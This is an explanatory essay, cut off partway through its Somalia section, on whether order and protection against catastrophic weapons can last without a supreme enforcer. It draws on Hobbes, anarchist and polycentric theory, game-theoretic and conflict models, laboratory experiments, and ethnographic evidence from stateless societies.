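# Can a world of widely distributed advanced technology do without an enforcer of last resort?

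## What is an enforcer of last resort, and who thinks the world could do without one?

An enforcer of last resort is a body that can compel any actor in its domain when every other means has failed, and that no one there can overrule. In most countries the state fills this role. Someone who ignores a neighbor's complaint, then a court order, then a fine, will eventually face the police, who are backed by an army that no resident can defeat. No such body exists above states, a condition political theorists call anarchy. Used this way, the word does not mean disorder or an absence of rules, and anarchists have long complained of the confusion. *Anarchism*, a text in the online Anarchist Library, quotes Alexander Berkman as writing that anarchism "is not bombs, disorder, or chaos".

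Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people could live decently in anarchy. The question gets harder when many people and groups hold technology that could do great harm, because an arrangement that deals well with theft and broken contracts may fail to stop one person from poisoning a city.

### Law, courts and government without an enforcer

Rules and courts can exist without an enforcer of last resort, as they do in international law. Pavel (2021) points out in *The Rule of Law and the Limits of Anarchy* that states have written treaties, set up international courts, and even agreed on rules about how to make rules. They also punish rule-breakers with sanctions, boycotts and broken diplomatic ties. But no one can make a powerful state comply. When an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016, China rejected the ruling, and its neighbors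 have not managed to push back. The United Nations Security Council has authority to enforce the peace, but each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot compel any of the five.

"Government" is a more ambiguous word. Long, in *Market Anarchism as Constitutionalism*, divides the work of any legal system into judging disputes, making the rules for judging them, and securing compliance. For Long, a government or state is an organization that claims a monopoly on this work in some territory and largely succeeds in keeping it by force. Other writers use "government" for the work itself, whoever does it. Murphy (2017), in *Libertarian Law and Military Defense*, recalls that Albert Jay Nock, the author of *Our Enemy, the State*, did not object to government in that sense. A state in Long's sense comes close to being an enforcer of last resort, but the work of government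 can go on without one.

Scholars disagree about whether law can exist without a supreme force. Thomas Hobbes wrote that where there is no common power there is no law. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, replies that this view conflates authority with coercion. Pavel takes a middle position. She argues that in a system based on consent, the parties can accept a rule but refuse the court that would apply it. States have done this with the Genocide Convention, where the clause that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction has drawn more reservations than any other. She concludes that law needs some coercion that does not depend on the wrongdoer's consent. This is a good argument for coercion, but it does not show that law needs an enforcer of last resort, because several bodies might each coerce wrongdoers without any of them being supreme. Pavel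 leaves that possibility open.

Long goes further and doubts that a true final arbiter exists anywhere. The US Supreme Court can strike down what Congress passes, Congress can start an amendment to get around the Court, and President Andrew Jackson ignored a ruling he disliked. Even a dictator depends on the obedience of people he could not overpower alone. Long is right that no single office or person is a final arbiter, but the branches of a working state can together overpower any resident, which is enough to meet the definition. Some states meet it more fully than others.

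Long's point also implies, though, that people can keep the peace without a final arbiter. If they couldn't, the members of the arbiter would need another one over them, and so on without end. Every functioning state therefore contains armed officials who settle their disputes with nobody above them. But this argument does not establish whether rival firms or rival nations would cooperate as reliably as officials who share a treasury and a chain of command.

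### Four arrangements

Suppose a farmer keeps a tank of poison gas uphill from a village and refuses to move it.

With no enforcer, the villagers can plead with him, refuse to trade with him, or band together to seize the tank. Whether they succeed depends on how many of them there are and how brave they are.

Where there are several rival enforcers, the villagers call their protection agency, a firm or association that sells clients protection and the enforcement of their rights, and the farmer calls his own. If both agencies accept the same judge, the loser's agency stands aside and the tank is removed. If they do not, the outcome depends on which agency is stronger or cares more. This is one form of polycentric order, in which several independent centers make and enforce rules and none is supreme.

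In a world of states with no authority above them, the police come and take the tank away. But if the hill lies across a border and the tank belongs to the neighboring country's army, the village's government can only protest, impose sanctions or fight.

A single world enforcer could remove the tank in either case, but if the enforcer had put it there, the villagers would have no one else to ask for help.

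Long observes that almost every legal system in history has had competing standards and competing enforcers, so polycentricity is a matter of degree. The world as a whole, though, is clearly a world of states with no enforcer above them. Doing without an enforcer within a country would mean dismantling something that exists, whereas the world already does without one, and the people who want a global enforcer are proposing something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes a school of international relations, the "international society" theorists, who regard the present arrangement as a real society with norms and authoritative rules, and a world government as unnecessary and possibly dangerous.

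### Hobbes's argument, and what technology does to it

The classic case for a common power is in chapter 13 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes begins by arguing that people are equal in that anyone can be killed by others. They differ in strength, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to ignore the rest safely.

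Hobbes argues that people with roughly equal power have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, each thinks they might win, so they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to come and take it. The key step is that, since each person knows this about the others, the reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means mastering others before they can become a threat. Even people who would gladly live within modest bounds must do this, because some others take pleasure in conquest for its own sake, and those who only defended themselves would not last long against them. Hobbes adds glory, which makes men fight over a word or a smile, as a third cause of quarrel alongside competition for gain and distrust.

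The result is a war of every man against every man. Hobbes counts as war the whole time that people are disposed to fight and nobody has assurance of peace, even when there is no actual fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. As long as this lasts, nobody farms, builds or trades on any scale, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

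Hobbes's evidence is thin. He notes that people lock their doors even where there are laws and officers, which shows that they distrust one another but not what they would do without laws and officers. He asserts that many peoples in America live in this brutish condition but describes none of them. His best example is civil war, which shows what happens when a state collapses among people who relied on it. People long used to living without a state might do better.

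Hobbes also saw that kings have no common power over them and live in what he calls the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and spies at work. His argument does not demand a king over the kings, he says, because rulers protect the industry of their subjects even while they threaten each other, so the misery of the individual state of nature does not follow. A farmer inside a fortified kingdom can still bring in a harvest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes even allowed that leagues between states could be lawful and profitable for as long as they lasted. A century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau was more critical, complaining that people had guarded against private wars only to start national wars "a thousand times more terrible".

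Both halves of the argument depend on how much damage people can do. Hobbes's weakest man could kill one strong man, by attacking him in his sleep or with the help of friends. A weapon that lets him kill thousands alone makes people more equal in Hobbes's sense, and makes that equality more dangerous. Such weapons also weaken Hobbes's reason for exempting states, because a state that cannot keep missiles or pathogens out of its cities no longer protects its subjects' industry. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, built on this to predict that a world state is inevitable. Deudney has since rejected a world state as impractical and favors a federal system of mutual restraint with no ruler on top.

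### The positions

Social anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, Mikhail Bakunin and Peter Kropotkin would replace the state with communes, voluntary associations and mutual aid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017), Proudhon was one of the first writers to embrace anarchism explicitly, and he held that private property leads to despotism and that society is at its best in "the union of order with anarchy".

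Market anarchists, such as Murray Rothbard, David Friedman, Long and Murphy, would keep private property and have judges and protection agencies compete for customers. Robert Nozick argued that one agency would come to dominate and turn into a state.

Theorists of polycentric order, most famously the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, argue that many overlapping decision-making centers can often govern better than a single one, but few of them want to abolish the state.

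Advocates of decentralized defense would rather change the technology than the institutions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. He calls his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

Other writers disagree with all of these, holding that some technologies require an enforcer. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that if some invention made mass destruction easy, civilization could survive only with far stronger global governance or preventive policing, meaning surveillance and interception that stop an act before anyone completes it. He leaves open whether there is any such invention to be discovered.

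### Who pays for protection, and what it costs

Much of the disagreement is about how to pay for protection. Protection is often a public good, a benefit that reaches people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Murphy, who believes private firms could defend a stateless country, gives the example of ten insurance companies that would all be liable for the damage from an invasion. Each offers a bounty of $50 for every enemy casualty, or $500 in total. A company that drops out saves its $50 and still gets whatever protection the other $450 buys, so each has a reason to offer little or nothing. A state avoids this problem by taxing everybody. Murphy concedes that the companies' total might fall short of the ideal amount. He thinks it would be more than enough against real invasions, but he offers this as an opinion, without an estimate to support it.

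How much protection people need to buy depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the relative cost of carrying out a given attack and of preventing it from succeeding. Suppose a thief needs a $100 drill to get through a warehouse door, and a $20 steel plate defeats the drill. Owners can then protect themselves. But if a $100 cutting torch comes on the market and only a $5,000 door resists it, attacking costs less than defending, and the conflict becomes offense-dominant. Owners who cannot afford the new door will want somebody to hunt down thieves or keep a list of who buys torches.

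Hobbes took a side on this without using the term. Anticipation, or striking first, is reasonable only where it works better than standing guard. If good defenses were cheap, people content with modest holdings could rely on them, and there would be much less pressure toward general war. This is why advocates of decentralized defense concentrate on improving defenses.

### Ordinary order and rare catastrophe

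People who argue about "anarchy" often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether ordinary order can last without an enforcer of last resort, and the second is whether people can prevent rare catastrophic acts without one.

Ordinary order means that most debts get paid, most disputes end in a settlement, and most people can walk home safely. It tolerates some failures, so a city of a million people with ten murders a year is peaceful by world standards. But if each of those ten killers could kill a hundred thousand people, the city would be empty within the year, even though its people were no less honest and its courts no worse. An institution that restrains all but ten people in a million keeps ordinary order very well, but it can't protect a city from weapons that powerful.

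The means differ as well. Hobbes's common power works by keeping people in awe, and he lists the fear of death first among the passions that incline men to peace. That fear, like the prospect of ostracism, a lawsuit or a canceled insurance policy, works only on people with something to lose. None of these threats deters what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered badly for it. They have to be stopped before they act, because punishment would come too late.

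An enforcer of last resort is therefore not sufficient either. Today's states can overpower almost any resident they identify, but they cannot reliably detect what a small group is doing in a rented laboratory in time to stop it. Bostrom accordingly places the present world, states included, in a "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and actors with very diverse motives.

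Evidence about one problem therefore carries over poorly to the other. A stateless society that kept the peace for centuries is good evidence about debts and feuds, but if nobody in it could have killed a city's population, it is not evidence that such a society would have prevented the attempt. Likewise, someone might accept a supreme enforcer for a handful of weapons and still want private courts and voluntary associations for everything else. In 1946 Albert Einstein proposed an enforcer nearly that limited, a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have the "sole disposition of offensive weapons".

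## Why would people keep the peace if nobody could force them to?

People who expect to meet again have a reason to behave well that passing strangers lack. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, reads Hobbes as in effect analyzing a single encounter. He credits the Scottish philosopher David Hume with a more dynamic account, in which people weigh future gains and the size of the group matters. Economists and political scientists have since developed this idea into a theory of self-enforcing order, an arrangement that each person has an interest in following as long as the others do.

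### Meeting again

The usual starting point is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two neighbors each choose whether to raid the other's property or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff R, say 3. If only one raids, the raider gets T, say 5, and the victim gets 0. If both raid, each gets P, say 1. Raiding gives the higher payoff whatever the other neighbor does, so two people who meet only once will both raid and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

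Now suppose they meet again and again, with no known last meeting, and each follows a simple rule: hold back until the other raids, and from then on raid every time. People care less about later payoffs, so each round of delay multiplies a payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. It is low for impatient people, and also for people who doubt that there will be a next round. A neighbor who always keeps the peace gets

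R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

while a neighbor who raids today gets T now and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the peace pays at least as well if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so neighbors who value the next round at least half as much as this one can keep the peace without an enforcer. But the threshold rises with the gain from a successful raid. If a raid brought 101 instead of 5, they would have to value the next round at least 98% as much as this one. The rule also works only if the victim can still hit back in the next round.

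When people deal with each other repeatedly, peace is possible but not certain. Leeson, Coyne and Boettke (2006), in *Converting social conflict*, point out that a repeated game in which cooperation can last normally has infinitely many other stable outcomes, many of them violent. Two neighbors who each expect a raid will keep raiding, because neither gains by stopping alone. Which outcome people reach depends on what they have learned to expect of each other. In the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's *War or peace?* (2006), people in anarchy adjust their conduct as they learn from repeated encounters. Some of these populations settle into peace, but a small percentage of "dominators" can be enough to cause general war, because the others gradually imitate them.

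### Reputation and punishment by third parties

Most people deal with many others, so losing one partner may not hurt much. Suppose a trader deals with n partners in turn, one each round, with the same payoffs as before. If only the partner he cheats punishes him, the punishment doesn't start until that partner's turn comes again, n rounds later. The threat then deters cheating only if δⁿ ≥ 0.5. For a trader with a δ of 0.9, it works with six partners (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not with seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

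Reputation solves this problem if every partner hears about the cheating and refuses to cooperate from then on. The punishment then starts in the next round, and the threshold goes back to 0.5 however many partners there are. Third parties can also punish on behalf of a victim who is dead or too weak to retaliate.

But news has to travel. Suppose each later partner has heard about the cheat with probability q. He gets P from those who know and T from those who don't, and the same algebra as before gives

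δq ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Poor information does exactly as much damage as impatience. With a δ of 0.9, at least 56 percent of a cheat's later partners must know that he cheated. That is easy in a village but much harder in a city, where he can move across town or change his name.

Third parties must also be willing to punish. A merchant who boycotts a cheat gives up a profitable sale, and most of the benefit goes to other merchants. Punishment is therefore a public good, and the temptation to leave it to others grows with the size of the group. People can counter this by boycotting anyone who breaks the boycott, but then they need to know who kept dealing with the cheat as well as who cheated.

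Leeson and colleagues are fairly optimistic that people can keep the peace without being forced to. They argue that a little cooperation gives people a reason to set up boycotts, private courts and other ways of protecting further cooperation, and that people who come to rely on one another for food have more to lose by cheating. Medieval merchants and Icelanders built such institutions. But the argument applies only to people who want to keep dealing with their neighbors. A debtor about to flee the country or a gang leader who expects to be dead by spring has a δ close to zero, meaning he gives almost no weight to future dealings, so the threat of a bad reputation hardly deters him.

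### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

Even people willing to punish wrongdoers can fail if they disagree about who deserves punishment. Suppose a miller gives customers less flour than they paid for after a drought. Some villagers think the drought excuses him and others don't. If each of ten villagers has a 70 percent chance of judging him guilty, independently of the others, and a boycott needs eight of them to work, it will succeed only 38 percent of the time. Villagers who foresee this will hesitate to start one.

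Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, modeled this difficulty in *What Is Law?* (2012). Two buyers deal with one seller. Either can boycott the seller after bad conduct, but a buyer loses something by boycotting, and the seller is deterred only if both take part. Each buyer has a private idea of what counts as bad conduct and cannot be sure that the other shares it. Hadfield and Weingast propose a single, publicly known way of classifying conduct as wrongful or not. If each buyer expects the other to boycott whenever the seller's conduct is classified as wrongful, boycotting is worth the loss. This can work even if the classification doesn't exactly match either buyer's own views, as long as each is better off with it than with no joint punishment.

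The person who classifies needs no power to compel anyone. In the village it could be an elder whose rulings everybody knows. The elder is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, which lets people coordinate because each expects the others to look to it. Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar features of law from this role. The rulings have to be public, clear, stable and general, or people cannot predict what their neighbors will do.

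This is probably the best theoretical answer to the claim that law requires a supreme force. It separates two jobs that a state usually does together, deciding what is wrong and punishing it, and requires only the deciding to happen in one place. Ordinary people do the punishing by withdrawing something the wrongdoer wants. This kind of punishment is weak against a miller who owns the only mill, and weaker against a miller who also has an army.

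### When fighting is an investment

In real conflicts, unlike in the repeated game between neighbors, the winner often grows stronger and can use the winnings to fight again. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when anarchy can survive this. He thought of anarchy as a fragile spontaneous order in which people can both take resources and defend them. His examples include nations competing for the globe's resources, gold-rush miners fighting off claim jumpers, and male elephant seals.

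Each contestant in the model divides what it has between production and fighting. A contest success function, a formula giving each side's expected success from what the sides invest in a conflict, then determines who gets how much:

relative success = (F₁/F₂)^m

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and m is the decisiveness of fighting. A side that makes twice the effort of the other gets about 1.4 times as much when m is 0.5, twice as much when m is 1, and four times as much when m is 2.

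Each side pays for its fighting out of what it holds. Call the holdings H₁ and H₂, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of them that the sides spend on fighting, so that F₁ = f₁H₁ and F₂ = f₂H₂. Once the holdings settle down, their ratio must equal the relative success that they pay for:

H₁/H₂ = (f₁H₁/f₂H₂)^m

Collecting the holdings on the left gives (H₁/H₂)^(1−m) = (f₁/f₂)^m, and therefore

H₁/H₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m)).

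The exponent grows very quickly as m approaches 1. The table shows what happens if one side spends a 20 percent higher share of its resources on fighting than the other.

| Decisiveness m | Exponent m/(1−m) | Ratio of holdings | Weaker side's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.2 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 32 | 3% |

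At m = 1 the ratio never settles. Each round of fighting multiplies it by another 1.2 until one side has practically everything.

Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if the decisiveness of fighting (m) is low enough that extra effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if incomes stay above the minimum that the contestants need to survive. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Suppose two clans share land that yields 100 units of food, and m is 0.9. The weaker clan ends up with 16 units and uses a quarter of them for fighting, which leaves 12. If it needs 15 to live, it will starve or submit. When anarchy breaks down, it may turn into a hierarchy or into what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", in which people no longer hold and defend resources.

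Decisiveness depends partly on weapons. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005), a survey of this literature, suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War were more decisive (had a higher m) than the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Technology can therefore make anarchy less stable even if nobody becomes greedier.

The economist Kevin Dowd objected in 1997 that the contestants in Hirshleifer's model cannot make deals. People who lose by fighting have good reason to seek an agreement that avoids it, and a model without such agreements makes anarchy look more warlike than it needs to be. Skaperdas's survey supports Dowd. Suppose two equally armed countries dispute 100 units of output, and a war would destroy 20 of those units. Each country can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. If they are averse to risk, they will accept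 an even wider range of deals. War can still break out when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning.

A deal avoids the losses of war, but both sides still spend on weapons because each side's share depends on how well armed it is. In Skaperdas's basic model, two identical countries each spend a fraction m/(1 + m) of their resources on arms even if they never fight, which is a third at m = 0.5 and half at m = 1. The less productive country also tends to get the larger share. A country that produces food well gives up more food for each weapon it makes, so it makes fewer weapons. At m = 1, a country four times as productive as its neighbor arms half as much and keeps only a third of their combined output. Skaperdas warns against taking this literally, since richer countries are often stronger too, but he notes that tribal federations from Central Asia repeatedly conquered more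 productive states.

The breakdown at high decisiveness is also less certain than the formula suggests. Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, instead modeled each side as a group whose members face a collective action problem, and found that a mixture of fighting and production stays stable even when m is above 1, though it becomes easier to disrupt as m rises. A likely reason is that free riding, usually a problem for defenders, also holds attackers back, because a soldier who bears the whole risk of an attack gets only a small part of the loot.

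### Whether equality of power can last

Hirshleifer's two conditions concern weapons and incomes, but in the economist Freddie Papazyan's model the number of contestants also matters. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society of N family lines that compete for power, which could mean weapons or money for lobbying. Building power takes resources, and building it faster takes more resources per unit. Power also decays without upkeep. In each period, one family line wins a fixed prize. A line's chance of winning depends on how far its power is above or below everyone else's, and even the powerless have a small chance.

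Papazyan proves that such a society can settle into only three kinds of stable state. Either all players are equal, or a few hold all the power, or one does. Equality with everyone at full strength lasts only as long as

λ(N − 1)/N² > c

where λ measures how strongly power affects the outcome and c is the cost of maintaining the last unit of power. The left side is what a player gains by keeping that last unit. With two players it is λ/4, but in a large group it shrinks toward λ/N, because one more unit makes little difference against a crowd of equals. Players then let their power lapse. In one of Papazyan's simulations λ is 4 and c is 0.3. With those values equality can hold among twelve players and fails among thirteen. Dictatorships and small enough oligarchies can remain stable at any population size, because the powerful face few serious rivals and the powerless gain too little by challenging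 them.

If this is right, power that starts out evenly spread in a large society will stay that way only if something outside the competition intervenes. Papazyan adds that whoever intervenes becomes another player in that competition.

Much depends on the model's assumptions. The players care only about their own generation's payoff. If they were patient enough, equality at full strength would be the only stable state. The prize also stays the same size as the population grows, and Papazyan shows that equality can survive in large societies if resources grow fast enough. Most importantly, players cannot form coalitions. In Hobbes's account the weak can always combine to bring down the strong, and third-party punishment is a coalition too, so the model leaves out the main thing that might keep power equal. An oligarchy is also not an enforcer of last resort. Five equally powerful families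 with nobody above them are still in anarchy with one another, even if everybody else has to obey them.

### Anarchy in the laboratory

Economists have studied how people behave in small artificial anarchies. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, ran three sessions, each with ten University of Pittsburgh undergraduates. In each of 30 rounds, every student chose to be a producer or a predator, under neutral labels. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defense, and could not talk to one another. Duffy and Kim made predation very effective by setting the parameter for its effectiveness to 3.4. A value of 1 would have led about half the players to become predators. They predicted that, at 3.4, seven of the ten students would become predators and the producers would spend 70 percent of their time on defense.

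In the last ten rounds, there were 7.5 predators on average, and producers spent 56 percent of their time on defense. In one session that went much worse, producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defense, and twice all ten students chose predation, so there was nothing to take and nobody earned anything. Duffy and Kim identify this with Hirshleifer's amorphy.

Three more sessions had an eleventh student, "the agent", who set one level of defense for all producers at the start of each round. The agents soon found that a level of 80 percent made predation unprofitable, and in the last ten rounds there were on average 0.6 predators. All three agents later tried lowering defense to 70 percent, hoping that people would keep producing, but the number of predators rose to between four and eight. Average earnings for a session were $34.95 with an agent and $28.60 without one.

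Duffy and Kim take this as support for the state's role in preventing free riding on defense. However, the agents were unusually good rulers, because they earned exactly what a producer earned and could not use their office for anything else. They controlled how well producers guarded themselves but had no power over predators. Duffy and Kim did not test whether a recommendation alone would have worked as well. If it had, the producers would have needed advice more than they needed a ruler.

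Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, gave people more freedom. They recruited 72 George Mason University students for twelve sessions of six. Each person started with 19 to 29 units, depending on a quiz, and could leave them earning money or move them into offense or defense. An attack succeeded with probability o/(o + d), where o was the attacker's offense and d the target's defense, which is the contest success function with m equal to 1. Everyone could chat, and in half of the sessions people could also form groups that pooled their defense and could also pool their offense.

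Peace would have been much more profitable. Someone with an average endowment who left it earning for the full 40 minutes and lost nothing would have made $44.35, while participants made $14.50 on average. The share of units left earning was 35.1 percent in the sessions without groups and 27.7 percent in those with groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only four of the twelve sessions reached full cooperation, two with groups and two without.

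The successful sessions look a lot like what the theory of repeated games predicts. In one, a participant proposed that everyone stop taking, the group agreed that "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them", and nobody attacked again. In another, one person broke the truce by taking a unit, and the victim took one back. Peace then held for the rest of the session, and people even began to return what they had stolen earlier.

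Other sessions failed in ways the theory also predicts. In one without groups, most participants wanted a truce, but one would not answer and kept open the threat of attack. The others never reached an agreement without him. Groups did not help much. In one session, all six people joined the same group and went on plundering one another. Participants used "they" or "them" about ten times per session with groups and about twice per session without groups. Smith and colleagues suspect that groups encouraged people to think in terms of us and them.

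The participants were anonymous strangers with less than an hour together, and the instructions forbade threats and side payments in the chat, which are two of the main tools of self-enforcing order. Real communities have more ways to keep the peace. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that people will reliably make peace just because they benefit from it. A third of the groups made peace, and success seems to have depended on whether somebody proposed a truce early and the rest went along.

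### Someone who wants destruction

Everybody in these models wants to end up with more. Hirshleifer's contestants fight over land because they want to use it, and Duffy and Kim's predators need producers to rob. Skaperdas says one of the main reasons rivals settle is that war is destructive. The silent participant who blocked the truce could take other people's units but could not destroy them.

Someone who wants destruction for its own sake counts the damage as a benefit. Suppose he values general war (P) at 4 and peace (R) at 3, while T is still 5. The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is then (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so he will not keep the peace however patient he is, even if everyone he meets knows what he has done.

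## How peaceful and how lasting have societies without a state been?

For most of human history nobody lived under a state, and some peoples remained outside state control until the twentieth century. Their history tests whether repeated dealings, reputation and punishment by third parties keep the peace in practice as well as in theory.

### The Nuer

The Nuer are cattle herders of the upper Nile, in what is now South Sudan. In *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard (1940) put their number at about 300,000, in villages of fifty to several hundred people. Their tribes ranged from a few hundred members to about 45,000, and none had a government. He called this an "ordered anarchy" (quoted in *Evans-Pritchard's The Nuer*) and said the Nuer had no law, if law means judgments by an impartial authority with power to enforce them.

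If a man killed someone from his own tribe, the dead man's kin had a duty to avenge him, but a payment of cattle could prevent or end a feud. The killer took refuge with a leopard-skin chief, a mediator with ritual standing but no power to command. The chief waited for tempers to cool and then asked the dead man's kin to accept cattle, usually forty or fifty head. Honor required them to refuse at first, but they agreed when he pressed them, sometimes by threatening to curse them.

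Kinship also limited how far a quarrel could spread. Two neighboring villages might feud with each other but stand together against a more distant part of the tribe, and the whole tribe was supposed to unite against outsiders. *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940) describes this system of descent as largely holding the tribe together, as a king might elsewhere. Someone who attacked a neighbor could expect the neighbor's relatives to join in, although they did not always come. The Nuer also needed one another because food often ran short and people from different villages had to share water in the dry season, so it was harmful to leave a feud unsettled.

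All of this worked best among neighbors. Men of the same village tried to fight only with clubs, and they settled their feuds easily. Feuds between large sections of a tribe could go on for years. Nuer tribes had no way to arrange compensation with one another, so a killing between tribes could only lead to war, though even then they did not spear or enslave each other's women and children. The Nuer showed less restraint toward the neighboring Dinka, whom they raided constantly and often brutally. In the nineteenth century the Nuer took most of what became eastern Nuerland from the Dinka.

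The Nuer held off Arab slave raiders and ignored the Egyptian government. British troops broke their resistance between 1928 and 1930. According to *A Manual of Nuer Law* (1954), the colonial government then set up chiefs' courts that built on the old customs of compensation. These customs therefore continued under an enforcer after the Nuer lost their independence.

### Trading with the strong and with strangers

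The Nuer had relatives and neighbors to rely on, but Leeson's *Coordination without Command* describes Africans who made peaceful deals with strangers or with people much stronger than they were. Such deals mattered because as much as a quarter of West Africa had no state on the eve of colonization. The stateless Tiv of Nigeria alone numbered nearly a million.

In nineteenth-century Angola, armed caravans went inland to fetch ivory, beeswax and rubber for European exporters. The villagers who produced these goods were mostly unarmed, and a boycott would not have protected them from robbery. They protected themselves by keeping almost nothing in stock, so a caravan that came to plunder found nothing to take and faced a long, expensive trip home. The villagers then offered to gather goods if the caravan paid in advance and came back later. Once it had paid, the caravan had a reason to keep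 the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans, and its guns gave the villagers a reason to deliver.

This solution worked only because the strong wanted goods that the weak had yet to produce. A caravan that wanted the land, or the villagers themselves, would have had no reason to lend. People in the region knew that danger well, because Angola had exported slaves, a trade outlawed in 1836.

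Traders who dealt with strangers relied on costly signs of good faith. A newcomer might give gifts, adopt local taboos, convert to the local religion and accept the local way of settling disputes. Suppose all this costs him goods worth 10. If he trades honestly and earns 3 a year, he recovers the cost within four years. If he plans to cheat once and leave for good with 8, he loses 2, so he has no reason to join. The method fails when a single betrayal brings in more than joining costs, as it would if he could get away with 50.

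### People who avoided states on purpose

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that living without a state can be a choice, rather than a stage before building one. About 100 million people now live in the highlands that run from Vietnam to northeastern India and include much of southwestern China. In Scott's view, many of their ancestors had fled the valley kingdoms over some two thousand years to escape taxes, forced labor, conscription and slavery. They grew root crops that a tax collector could not easily find or carry away, moved their fields often, and kept their groups small and loosely organized.

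The historian Victor Lieberman objected that Scott overstated the role of flight from the valleys and understated that of the hills' own ecology and history. Scott may well have exaggerated how deliberately people avoided the state, but the valley kingdoms depended on captured labor, and people ran away from them. This is evidence that some people preferred life without a state to life under the states they knew. It is weaker evidence about safety, since their main protection was distance. Scott says his argument stops applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills.

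### How many people died violently

Stateless peoples might have settled many disputes and still killed one another much more often than people under states do. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley, in *War Before Civilization* (1996), estimated that a typical tribal society lost about half a percent of its people to war each year. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker averaged war deaths across 27 nonstate societies, many of them from Keeley's list, and got 524 per 100,000 people per year. The annual US murder rate is around 5 per 100,000.

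Another measure is the share of all deaths that were violent. Pinker's average for prehistoric burial sites is about 15 percent, and the economist Samuel Bowles (2009) found that about 14 percent of adult deaths among hunter-gatherers were violent. Pinker's figure for the world in the twentieth century is about 3 percent, which includes deaths from wars, genocides and famines that governments caused.

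Critics have found faults in these lists. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson pointed out that Pinker's table of burial sites counts one Danish cemetery twice under different names, and argued that it favors sites famous for violence. Another anthropologist, Douglas Fry, noted that the supposed war deaths in two of Bowles's eight living or recent societies, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela, were killings by settlers from outside. Those people died at the edge of an expanding state, so their deaths shouldn't be attributed to the absence of a state.

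Fry also disputes what counts as war. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic hunter-gatherers. Over half were cases of one person killing another, often over a personal grudge, and nearly half of all the killings came from a single society, the Tiwi of Australia. This is good evidence that nomadic bands seldom fought wars, but much weaker evidence that they were safe, because people were also at risk of being murdered.

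Small numbers make all these rates hard to interpret. A band of 100 people with one killing every ten years has an annual rate of 100 per 100,000, twenty times the American rate, yet most of its members would remember only a few killings in their lives.

Newer studies count injuries on large numbers of skeletons. Linda Fibiger and colleagues (2023) examined the remains of more than 1,200 early farmers in northwestern Europe and found weapon injuries on more than one in ten. Joerg Baten and colleagues (2023) studied more than 3,500 skeletons from the ancient Middle East. Violence there peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, as the first large settlements grew. It fell while early states became established, then rose again after 1500 BCE. Stateless farmers seem to have often lived with much more violence than people in a well-run modern state. But the rates vary so much that the lack of a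 state cannot be the only cause.

### Somalia after 1991

Somalia lost its government in January 1991, when rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre. People there had modern weapons, and rival factions then fought to replace him. War and drought killed about 300,000 people in the following year. No faction won, and by the late 1990s most of the country was at peace without a central government.

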